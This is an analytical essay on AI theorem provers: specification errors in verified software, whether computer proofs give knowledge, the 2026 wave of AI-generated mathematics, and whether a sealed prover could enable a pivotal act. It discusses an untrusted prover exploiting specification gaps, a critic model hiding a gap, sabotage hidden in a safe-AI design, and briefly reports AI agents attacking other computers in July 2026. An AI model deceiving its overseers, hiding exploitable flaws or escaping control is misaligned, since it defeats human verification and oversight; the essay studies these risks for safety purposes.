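Software is closer than number theory to anything a pivotal act would need, and programmers have used proof assistants on it for years. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems designed to run on several computers that have to stay coordinated. All three came with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Many were serious, and some crashed servers.

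The study found the bugs where the verified parts met everything else, "namely in the specification, shim layer, and auxiliary tools", as José Miguel Faria quoted it in a mailing-list discussion in April 2017. The shim is a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols, which are the rules by which the computers coordinate.

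The notes for an MIT course, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. One of their examples is whether it requires a server to carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer sends "withdraw 100", the reply gets lost, and the customer's computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't cover repeats, a server that withdraws 200 can still satisfy it.

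Verification still achieved a lot in these systems. According to the study, their lack of protocol bugs contrasts sharply with the record of unverified distributed systems. Derek Jones objected in the same discussion that verification should be compared with other uses of the same effort, such as testing. Verification took considerable effort. Slides on Verdi from a University of Washington course list about 1,000 lines of program, 5,000 lines of work on one property and 30,000 on another. Machine-written proofs that took little effort would answer much of Jones's objection, but they wouldn't make the specification easier to get right.

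CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, has an even better record. According to an undated grant proposal from the University of Washington, studies had found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers but no case in which CompCert produced wrong code. One likely reason is that a compiler's task is unusually clear, since the program it produces has to do what the source code specifies.

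Most software has no such model to copy. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* argues that formal specifications are rarely complete and that a proof about a design doesn't cover the code people write from it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the study of the three systems supports it too. It also says that programmers would make many more mistakes building such systems without a specification.

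### Ways to test a specification

The simplest test of a specification is to try it on cases where people know the answer. For sorting, they check that it allows [1, 3, 3] and forbids the wrong outputs in the table. The wrong outputs matter most, because even the first version of the specification allows every correct output. Google DeepMind's collection contains 2,144 small test statements of this kind. When AlphaProof Nexus worked on conjectures about number sequences, it first had to prove that the formal definition gave the right opening terms.

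Proving a consequence of a specification covers more inputs than checking single cases. For the sorting specification, people can ask for a proof that every input has exactly one permitted output. The specification "the output is in order" fails this test because it allows many outputs. But "the output is empty" passes. The test catches a specification that demands too little but may miss one that demands the wrong thing, so people need to check single cases as well.

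A problem about Sidon sets shows why such checks are worthwhile. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The conjecture was that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set modulo some number *v*. In a perfect difference set, every remainder except 0 occurs exactly once as a difference between two members. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7. The version of the conjecture in Google DeepMind's collection accidentally allowed *v* = 0. Numbers never wrap around modulo 0, so this case is a different question about ordinary integers. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, spotted the mistake and had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of a corrected statement. They read the statement carefully themselves and also proved several "consistency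 checks" that the main proof didn't need.

Another remedy is to have two groups write the specification separately and then ask for a proof that the two versions are equivalent. The checker can verify that proof, so it doesn't matter who finds it. This catches most slips, such as a missing bracket or a forgotten zero, because two groups will rarely make the same one. It doesn't help when both groups work from the same faulty description. For example, the statement of Erdős problem 124 was missing a hypothesis, so every faithful translation would have been missing it too.

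Translating formal statements back into plain language lets people who can't read Lean take part, but the AI judge that approved so many of Herald's wrong translations used the same method. A model will naturally translate *balance* − *withdrawal* as "balance minus withdrawal", which looks right because it omits the convention that made the formal statement wrong.

Provers themselves are good tools for testing statements. Google DeepMind runs AlphaProof on new statements before adding them to the collection, and later provers keep trying to prove and disprove them. A surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is wrong, since some open problems really are easy.

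### How large a specification can be

None of this research measured how much specification a person can reliably understand, but a simple calculation shows why size matters. If each of *n* definitions has an independent chance *p* of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 1%, this is about 10% for ten definitions and 63% for a hundred. Most mistakes are minor, but an untrusted prover needs only one that it can exploit.

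The length of a formal statement is a poor guide to the risk of misstatement. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines of Lean, but they depend on a long chain of definitions. Those definitions are fairly safe because many mathematicians have used them to prove familiar results, and the proofs would have failed if the definitions were badly wrong. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests AI on conjectures about number sequences, considers misstatements relatively unlikely because the conjectures mostly involve integers and elementary operations. The hardest specifications to get right are those with many definitions that nobody has used for anything else. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, even the team behind seL4, the verified core of an operating system, had to revise its specification many times before it matched what they intended.

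People will want AI to help with specifications that are too large to write unaided. Most recent additions to Google DeepMind's collection already come from people working with AI tools. If the same untrusted system writes both the statement and the proof, it can choose a statement that reads well but has a gap it can exploit. People would then be trusting the system for any part of the statement they accepted without understanding. Text that people must read and judge also gives the system a way to influence them, which the one-bit box was meant to prevent.

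People can check some kinds of help from an AI they don't trust. If it says that a specification allows the output [1, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3], they can confirm this themselves. They can also let it prove that two versions are equivalent or that a specification has some consequence they wrote down, because the checker verifies those proofs. This way, an AI can help people understand a much larger specification than they could manage alone, as long as they write the central definitions and decide which consequences the specification must have.

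AI critics still raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems, many with known faults, and asked it to look for six kinds of error in each. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were real. People can check three false alarms for every real one when the specification is short. The missed 9% are a bigger worry, especially if the critic is as untrustworthy as the prover and deliberately omits a gap. People can plant known mistakes to test whether the critic reports them, but a capable critic might report those and still withhold a gap it could exploit.

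## What people gain by understanding a proof

People who have read a specification carefully and run the proof through several checkers understand the theorem's statement and know that it is true, but they may not know why. Number theorists understood the statement of the Riemann hypothesis but did not know whether it was true until November 2026, and they have only begun to work out why it is. Somebody who saw a headline about the proof may know that the hypothesis is true without being able to state it.

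Anyone who relies on a theorem needs to know that it is true, and somebody has to know what it says to apply it. It is less clear whether anybody has to know why it is true. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when a computer helped to prove a theorem about colouring maps.

### The four-colour theorem

The theorem is that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. Countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours, and every country has to be in one piece. A mapmaker who wants to give a country and its detached territories the same colour may need more than four.

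Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They argued that it would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in it, so no map needs five colours. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, report that the computer ran for more than a month, and that nobody has since found a proof a mathematician could check without a computer.

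In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in the proof assistant Coq, based on a later version of the argument that used 633 arrangements. This dealt with doubts about the original computer code and about the long part of the argument that Appel and Haken had checked by hand. But the proof gives no short explanation of why maps need at most four colors rather than five.

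### Is a computer's answer mathematical knowledge?

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof had changed what mathematics is. Mathematicians can normally check a proof step by step for themselves. Nobody could do this with the 1,834 cases, so belief in the theorem also depended on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably give true answers. That premise is about equipment, and people can support it only by experience. Tymoczko concluded that people did know the theorem, but only as they know the result of an experiment.

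Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed in 1980 that this knowledge was empirical, but they saw nothing new in it, because they thought mathematics had always been empirical in some sense. For example, someone who multiplies two long numbers by hand trusts the answer partly because they have learned from experience how often they make slips.

Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998. A mathematician in the middle of a proof often relies on her memory of having proved some smaller result. In Burge's view, she may trust that memory without evidence that it is reliable, unless she has a reason to doubt it. She is not running an experiment on her brain, and the smaller result still rests on the reasoning she remembers. He thought people could accept what others tell them on similar terms, and he extended the idea to computers that carry out human reasoning. Appel and Haken understood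 their program completely, and could in principle have said at any moment which case it was on and what it was doing there. Trusting a thermometer is different because it depends on more than reasoning.

Burge did not extend this trust to a mathematical genius whose reasoning nobody else can follow. If the genius has often been right, people have good reason to expect the next claim to be right too, but that reason is a track record, as it is with a good weather forecaster. A modern AI prover resembles this genius more than it resembles Appel and Haken's program.

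The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. Trained neural networks are an extreme case, since somebody can read every number inside one without learning what method it follows. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never misjudged whether a map needs more than four colours. On their account, if the network approved all 1,834 cases, people would have a strong reason to believe the four colour theorem, but not mathematical knowledge of it. If the network instead picked out one case as a counterexample and people confirmed it by hand, they would have mathematical knowledge that the theorem is false.

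Their solution is a proof checker that works as a person would, so that people can in principle say that it is on step 15,435 and applying a familiar rule of logic. People can then know the theorem through the checker, even if the network is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read. The philosophical argument therefore leads to an arrangement close to the one Arbital's dialogue reached for safety reasons.

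Burge's default trust lasts only while people have no reason for doubt, so it helps less when the prover may be hostile. Anyone who isolates a prover already has such a reason. The soundness bugs of summer 2026 gave people a reason to doubt the checkers too, and programmers responded with repairs and repeated tests, as Tymoczko would have expected. For someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem, it hardly matters whether the resulting knowledge counts as empirical. All these philosophers accept that people can know the four-colour theorem without having read the whole proof.

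### What people learn from knowing why

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, thought mathematicians objected to the Appel–Haken proof for another reason. In a 1994 essay, he wrote that few of them doubted the theorem, but they wanted to understand it as well as know it was true. He held that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites him for the view that producing formal arguments is not enough, because mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding.

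A weaker theorem about maps, that six colours are always enough, has a proof short enough to understand completely. Replace each country with a point, and join two points by a line if the countries are neighbours. On a flat map the lines never have to cross. If a connected drawing of this kind has *V* points, *E* lines and *F* areas between the lines (including the outside), Euler's formula says that

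*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

With three or more countries, each area has at least three lines around it and each line borders at most two areas, so 3*F* ≤ 2*E*. Putting this into the formula gives *E* ≤ 3*V* − 6. Each line has two ends, so the average number of neighbours is 2*E*/*V*, which is less than six. Some country therefore has at most five neighbours. People can take that country off the map, colour the rest, and put it back. Its neighbours use at most five colours, so the sixth is free. They colour the rest by the same method, removing one country at a time.

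Someone who follows this proof can see how to extend the theorem and where it would be a mistake to apply it. On the surface of a ring doughnut, the 2 in Euler's formula becomes 0, so the average number of neighbours can reach six, and the same argument gives seven colours. If each country may have two separate pieces, the lines may have to cross, and the proof fails at that step. Counting pieces instead of countries repairs it and gives twelve colours. Learning such things from 633 computer-checked cases is much harder.

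An explanation can also introduce ideas that matter more than the original question. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois explained which equations can be solved this way by studying the symmetries among their solutions. For instance, *x*⁵ = 2 can be solved with roots but *x*⁵ = *x* + 1 can't. His explanation helped create group theory, which mathematicians and physicists now use far outside the study of equations.

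Thurston also described what happened when he proved theorems faster than others could absorb them. Early in his career he proved many striking results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Colleagues began advising students to avoid the subject because he was using up its open problems, and within a few years most people had left, though he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. In his later work he put much more effort into giving other mathematicians the background they needed to join in.

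### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they formed 372 families of related results and came from a trial in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

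About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a formal proof might contain errors. It promised to correct mistakes quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

The first correction came a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another fourteen. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Somebody had to know how the three arguments depended on each other to see that one mistake invalidated them all.

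Mathematicians disagreed about the release, partly because they were judging different things. Some were judging what the model had proved. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one of the results would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counted dozens of outstanding results, according to *« De la pure folie »* (2026). Other mathematicians tried to learn from the papers and struggled. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems among them but could not make sense of it. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

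Kevin Buzzard, the Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. At the same rate, about 170 of the 722 would deserve a specialist's time, though number theory may not be typical. Andrew Sutherland, who later helped check the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but he worried that there might be serious errors in the half or more that no checker had approved.

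The claim that people read most closely concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero have real part exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claimed that none has a real part above 7/8, and a second claimed the weaker bound 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that people had edited the second manuscript to make it readable. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques had contributed to the work, said on 22 October that he believed the second manuscript was correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent proofs by AI.

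A month later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, which immediately implies both bounds. Nobody needs the October manuscripts any more to know that the bounds are true. Any value the manuscripts still have comes from their methods, which mathematicians must understand in order to use.

The full proof leaves people with even more to work out. Alpöge published a four-page note with the Lean code, but no ordinary paper. Mint quotes his admission that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note at length. In it, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov for a related problem, and expects others to simplify the proof greatly. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic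 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that they wanted a proof anyway because they expected it to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If that expectation was right, people still have to find the new mathematics or connection in the 17 million lines of Lean.

Experts may not be studying the argument that the checker approved. In September OpenAI published a 166-page solution of the Navier–Stokes problem together with a Lean proof. James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any understanding from it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen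 thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who read the paper to find out why the result holds are studying a proof that the checker hasn't approved.

### Proposals for coping with the flood

AI-assisted mathematics was growing before OpenAI's release. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Hundreds of mathematicians had already signed the Leiden Declaration, which warned that plausible but unreliable proofs put reviewers under increasing pressure, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

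Some proposals would reduce the effort needed to find out what is true. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the results with Lean proofs first. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI was far more cautious with Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. In late October it announced a 1,147-page proof that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, but withheld the proof while five physicists tried to convince themselves that it was correct. Hindustan Times notes that outsiders couldn't judge the claim in the meantime. Withholding a proof protects readers if it is wrong, but also keeps it from people who might find its mistakes.

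AGMAI, an advisory group of leading mathematicians whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, puts more weight on understanding. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the old rule that authors should understand their argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI consulted the group before the October release but evidently did not follow this request. Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians have long rewarded solved problems as a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI was exploiting this. A reader of his blog pointed to Hexagon, a new archive whose contributors must believe in good faith that their work is correct and of interest. The rules quoted on the blog don't require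 contributors to understand their work, so Hexagon can store results that mathematicians may not be able to explain until later.

Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to make longer-term plans. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends connected, curated collections of results and formal libraries guided by experts in each subject. It also calls for new forms of publication, including databases and expository work, and for hiring committees to change what they reward. The last recommendation may matter most, because a young mathematician who spends a year explaining an AI's proof currently gets less credit than one who proves something new. The October release has made this choice more pressing. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Tristan Buckmaster said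 the release had wiped out the research programmes of many people early in their careers.

AI could instead write the explanations. If people trust the model, this could help a great deal. They could ask it for a shorter proof or a list of the main intermediate results. A checker could confirm that every result on the list holds, but not that the list contains the ideas that matter. Asking an untrusted prover for explanations would also give it a reason to model its readers, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

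### When is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

Before anyone has a proof, people can often work out whether they will need to understand it by writing down what they would do if the theorem were true. A checked proof is enough if the plan uses only the theorem's statement, but somebody has to know why the theorem holds if the plan depends on adapting the argument to another case or getting ideas from it.

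Some uses of the Riemann hypothesis clearly require only that it is true. Any proof of it, understood or not, confirms the theorems that had assumed it. thezvi mentions a practical example, finding square roots modulo a prime *p* without random choices. Modulo 7, for instance, 1, 2 and 4 are squares, while 3, 5 and 6 are not. The usual method needs a number that is not a square. Half of the candidates qualify, so people pick at random until they find one, but this is not guaranteed to be quick. A generalised form of the hypothesis, which Alpöge says his method also proves, implies that there is always a non-square below 2(ln *p*)². For a prime of 300 digits this bound is less than a million, so a program that tries the numbers in order will find one within a million tries, even if the person running it knows nothing about the zeta function.

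A true theorem can also leave out information people need to use it. One of the October manuscripts claims that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows no faster than about *n*<sup>2.25</sup>, where the previous record was about *n*<sup>2.37</sup>. For *n* = 10,000, this would mean about a third as many steps if nothing else changed. But the theorem gives no bound on the constant that multiplies *n*<sup>2.25</sup>, which may be so large that the new method is slower on every computer anyone will build. The commentary that thezvi collected mentions no case so far in which it is faster in practice. People have to study how the method works to find out whether they can make it practical. If an AI supplied a faster program with a checked bound on its running time, they could use it without studying how it works.

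The same distinction applies to theorems that might contribute to a pivotal act. If a prover shows that a program meets its specification, people who are satisfied with the specification can run the program without knowing why the proof works. A theorem about how learning systems behave would help alignment researchers mainly by changing what they try next, and they would have to understand it for that to happen.

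## What a theorem prover could be used for

In Arbital's dialogue about the sealed prover, Bob agrees that Alice's final design "might actually work" but tells her it is "now useless". Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis. Bob asks how that would save the world, and she has no good answer. A checked proof of the hypothesis would not make anyone safer from AI. To make a prover part of a pivotal act, somebody has to name one or more theorems and explain how people would use them to prevent a catastrophe.

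### Why a working prover might be useless

Bob, who speaks for MIRI in the dialogue, says that most of its researchers' work is thinking of theorems. They rarely know exactly which theorem they need and lack only its proof, and he says that situation had never lasted more than about a week. If they had owned the box from the start, he says, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would have gained only a week or a month.

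A simple formula shows what this implies. Suppose proving takes up a share *s* of a research project, and a machine reduces that share to nothing. The project then goes

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. If *s* is one half, the speed doubles. A gain of one month in ten years means that *s* is below 1%. Bob's figure is a guess about one small group of theorists, and other safety researchers may spend more of their time on proofs. A fast prover could also change how they work, since they might try twenty versions of a definition in an afternoon and keep the one with the right consequences. But they would still have to invent the definitions.

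Alice then suggests that the machine could also propose theorems, perhaps along with an outline of a design for safe AI. Bob worries that a hostile AI would hide a trick in the design's decision theory, the rules for choosing between actions. One trick he lists is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to save 10<sup>15</sup> lives in return. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the expected gain is 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 1,000 lives, so an agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved will pay. A design could come with a flawless proof that its agents always maximise expected value, and anyone who knew about this weakness could still control them with false promises.

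In the 2022 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky turned Bob's complaint into a general claim: "There are no pivotal weak uses." He meant that no use of AI is both weak enough to be safe for that reason and strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. As he had told Ngo, once the first developer can destroy the world with AI, more and more others will be able to. If the biggest developers all hold back, they only delay this.
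2. A pivotal act therefore has to stop people who don't want to be stopped, and who are about as capable as the people trying to stop them.
3. If humans knew how to do this, they could do it now. Since they don't, they need a system that can find ways they were nowhere near finding themselves.
4. A system that can do that is not safe through weakness. People would have to design it to be safe, and keep it so.

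He also doubted that developers could train an AI for a pivotal act on cheap, safe practice tasks, because they could not let it fail a thousand times at an act such as destroying the world's GPUs. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that this argument did not account for the kind of system people were likely to build. He expected early powerful systems to learn many small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, at first working alongside many humans.

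The fourth step is the doubtful one for a narrow system. A prover might be far better than any human at finding proofs and still be weak at everything else. Yudkowsky's story about the aliens and the ABC conjecture describes such a case, so his argument doesn't rule it out in principle. His claim therefore depends on the real world having no suitable theorem, and the evidence for this is that nobody has found one.

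People disagree about how hard anyone has looked for weak pivotal acts. Yudkowsky wrote that none were known, "and not for want of people looking for them". azsantosk, who wrote *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* in 2022, thought that almost nobody was looking for powerful uses of a prover. The search takes a deep understanding of both mathematics and some other field. People who have it often lack money, and they had little to gain while no such prover existed. That last reason has largely disappeared, so a new search would be more useful now than it was then.

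People would also work with a prover. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo pointed out that humans will fill in whatever AI can't yet do. Yudkowsky expected such combinations to produce only marginally new things, each depending on one task that humans can't do or do much worse. He thought people would build profitable businesses on them and attempt nothing more ambitious. For a prover to matter more, somebody would need a plan in which every step except the proofs is ordinary human work.

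### Four questions about any proposed use

A proposed use of a prover has to survive four questions:

- Can people state the problem formally today?
- Would the answer change what other AI developers can do?
- Does the task need more than human ability? If people can already do it, they aren't waiting for a prover.
- Would other people, including governments, accept it?

The table gives short answers for five uses.

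| Use | Formal today? | Changes what other developers can do? | Needs more than human ability? | Acceptable to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mathematics | yes | hardly | often | yes |
| Money, monitoring and a ban | only small parts | yes, if the ban holds | mostly not | many would resist |
| Theorems about safe AI | not the important ones | only if they adopt the design | perhaps | probably |
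| AI programs that people can read | partly | only if they adopt the programs | yes | probably |
| Verified software | often | no, but it limits what a rogue AI can seize | no, but it takes too much labour | yes |

General mathematics fails only the second question, but it fails badly. Alice argues that the box could advance mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob has heard the same argument from people who want their favourite research to count as pivotal. Advancing mathematics is the kind of indirect help that Arbital's definition excludes. Better mathematics also helps everyone. For example, training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a practical new way to multiply them would help careless developers as much as careful ones.

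### Money, monitoring and a ban

azsantosk's plan is the most complete proposal for getting from a prover to a pivotal act, although its author called it "a stupid plan" to encourage others to improve it. It has three steps:

1. Use the AI to earn at least $100 billion. azsantosk suggested finance, nuclear energy, materials science and several other fields.
2. Spend the money on an international organisation that watches for dangerous AI research.
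3. Persuade people to stop such research, and support an international ban.

azsantosk had first designed the plan for an AI that answers questions of any kind. A prover could replace it, the post argues, if it is also strong in computer science and people can define its tasks formally. By the post's figures, the US National Security Agency spends $10 billion a year and the Central Intelligence Agency $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. azsantosk thought a new organisation could do better than these agencies because it would have no entrenched bureaucracy and no political leaders changing its priorities.

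The ban was the part azsantosk had thought about least. The organisation would first need international support, and would try to become the recognised authority on the subject. It could then use diplomacy to deal with the few governments running large projects. As computers improved, however, a lone genius might eventually do dangerous research in a garage. To prevent this, azsantosk proposed an agreement to stop computing power from growing, and perhaps a rule restricting the most advanced chips to closely monitored cloud companies.

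One reader of the post objected that azsantosk had described two separate plans, the first for getting rich and the second for spending a fortune on saving the world. The reader said that many clever people were already trying to make money with AI, and thought that if the second plan was good, its supporters would be more likely to get the money from a very rich person or a government than to earn it themselves. azsantosk agreed and added that a rich backer could start at once without waiting for a prover.

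Given that concession, the prover adds little to the plan. Earning the money doesn't require it, and Arbital lists making a billion dollars on the stock market among acts that are not pivotal. azsantosk also proposed using the AI to break codes and find ways into other people's computers. This would help with monitoring, but it would be a hostile act that few governments would tolerate.

The ban would change what other developers can do, but nobody can make countries agree to it by proving a theorem. Yudkowsky called it politically crazy to think that banning AI would be as easy as banning chemical weapons, in autumn 2021 comments on a document by Ngo, published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. People hated chemical weapons, and few private companies made large profits from the equipment that could produce them. AI is profitable, and many countries would have to give it up. He thought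 getting them to do so would take credible threats of military action against former allies.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the chemical weapons ban. Even a signed treaty may fail, as when the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after agreeing not to have one. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips all came from a single supply chain, which relied on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. He guessed that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, replacing them would take between two and ten years. Yudkowsky found that reasonable and became somewhat less pessimistic about controlling chips. Whether a ban is possible therefore depends mostly on chip production and diplomacy.

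### Theorems about safe AI

The most direct use of a prover would be to prove that a design for a powerful AI is safe. One difficulty shows up as soon as someone tries to write the theorem. Let *W* be a description of the world that gives the outcome *W*(*a*) of every possible action *a*, and let *U* be a score for how good each outcome is. A design *f* reads the description and picks an action. The theorem might be that the design always picks a best one:

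*U*(*W*(*f*(*W*))) ≥ *U*(*W*(*a*)) for every action *a*.

If there are finitely many actions, this is easy to prove, because a program that tries each action in the description and returns the one with the highest score satisfies it. For example, if locking the door leads to a quiet night with a score of 1, and leaving it open leads to a burglary with a score of 0, the program returns "lock the door".

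A realistic version would have to limit the amount of computation, which makes the theorem much harder to prove. Even then, it would show only that the AI chooses well if people give it a correct description of the world, *W*, and the right scores. Anyone who could write down "this does what we asked and causes no disaster" precisely enough for a checker would have solved most of the problem, and might be able to build the safe AI without a prover. Any proof about a system that acts in the physical world also depends on *W* being accurate.

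A more modest theorem would leave the choice of goal to people. It might establish that a certain training method always produces a system that pursues the goal it was trained to pursue, and not some other goal that earned the same rewards. This would be useful even if people later chose a bad goal, because developers currently can't reliably give an AI any particular goal. But there is no generally accepted definition of what it means for a neural network to pursue a goal, so nobody can state this theorem either.

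Bob's complaint could become outdated if somebody finds a good definition. A strong prover could then work out its consequences very quickly, and some of those might show developers what to build. They would also have to want to build it. A rival who can train a more profitable system without the guarantee has a reason to ignore the theorem, unless the safe design is just as good or the law requires it.

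### AI programs that people can read

A prover that answers search questions could look for AI programs instead of theorems about them. For example, people could ask:

*Is there a program of at most 5,000 characters that correctly reads 99% of these 10,000 handwritten digits, and takes at most a billion steps?*

A checker can confirm that a program passes the test by running it, so no separate proof is needed. If such a program exists, people can find the first one in alphabetical order with the same kind of yes-or-no questions they would use for a puzzle. They would then have a few pages of code to read, instead of the neural network full of numbers that developers have today.

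A limit on the program's length can be stated formally, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the program. The rule in the Collatz conjecture fits into three lines of code, and mathematicians still don't know whether repeating it always leads to 1. A high score on 10,000 images also doesn't show how the program will handle the next one. Asking for an understandable program would require a formal definition of understanding, which nobody has.

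Many useful abilities may not fit into a short program. A program that answers questions about every known disease must contain the facts in some form, so it can't be much shorter than the best compressed medical encyclopaedia. If a short program for general intelligence exists, finding it could make matters worse, because anybody could copy it, and if it ran on ordinary computers, controlling advanced chips would no longer help. Shulman had similarly expected bans to be far harder to enforce if dangerous AI needed very little computing power.

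### Software that intruders can't break

Verified software does better on the four questions. People can already state what a compiler or the core of an operating system should do, and they have proved such programs correct by hand. The obstacle is labour, since the proofs for a system like Verdi can be many times longer than the program. A prover that wrote these proofs with little human effort would let people verify far more of the software they depend on. Almost everyone would welcome this, except criminals and spies who exploit software flaws.

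Better software would help if an AI escaped from its developers or attacked other computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Each flaw that people fix beforehand leaves such an AI one fewer way to get money or computing power, or to copy itself.

Commenting on Critch (2022), *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, anonymousaisafety, who described a career in hardware and software systems, argued that people can already build computers that outsiders effectively can't hack. Such a machine runs fixed code, accepts very few kinds of input, and compares its results with those of duplicate machines. Attackers usually get in by simpler means, such as leaving infected USB sticks where somebody will plug them in, and a proof about a program doesn't prevent its owner from giving away the password.

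So verified software reduces the damage a rogue AI can do, but leaves every developer free to build one. A company with its own data centre can train a dangerous system on perfectly secure machines. Old equipment would also remain in use for years after its replacement was available. Verified software is probably the best use on the list, but it is still not pivotal by Arbital's definition.

### The acts on Arbital's list

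Arbital's own candidates for pivotal acts by limited AI systems include making humans so much more intelligent that the best of them clearly surpass everyone alive today. Others are copying human researchers into fast computers, preventing hostile superintelligences from appearing, and building molecular machines that lead directly to one of these outcomes. Arbital counts a costly, unreliable gain of five IQ points as not significant enough to qualify, and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120 as borderline.

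At the speed described on Arbital, each copied researcher would have about 27 years to think for every day that passed outside. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, preferred copying researchers to destroying GPUs. He imagined thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who could follow AI projects worldwide and step in before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property.

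A prover can't do this alone because most of what is missing isn't mathematical. To copy a brain, people have to learn from experiments which of its details matter, then build equipment to measure those details in a real brain. A prover could show that a program correctly simulates a given set of equations, but biologists would have to find out whether a brain follows those equations. Arbital also warns that a sufficiently detailed brain scan could lead to disaster if somebody used it to work out how the brain learns and then built an AI on the same principles.

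In his comments on Ngo's document, Yudkowsky said he was quite comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one that designed molecular machines. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and thought it was no coincidence that only the second could lead to a pivotal act. The Riemann proof five years later is consistent with this. Most of the abilities that make Arbital's pivotal acts possible, such as running experiments and inventing machines, are ones people hoped to avoid by building only a prover.

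### Does anyone have to perform a pivotal act?

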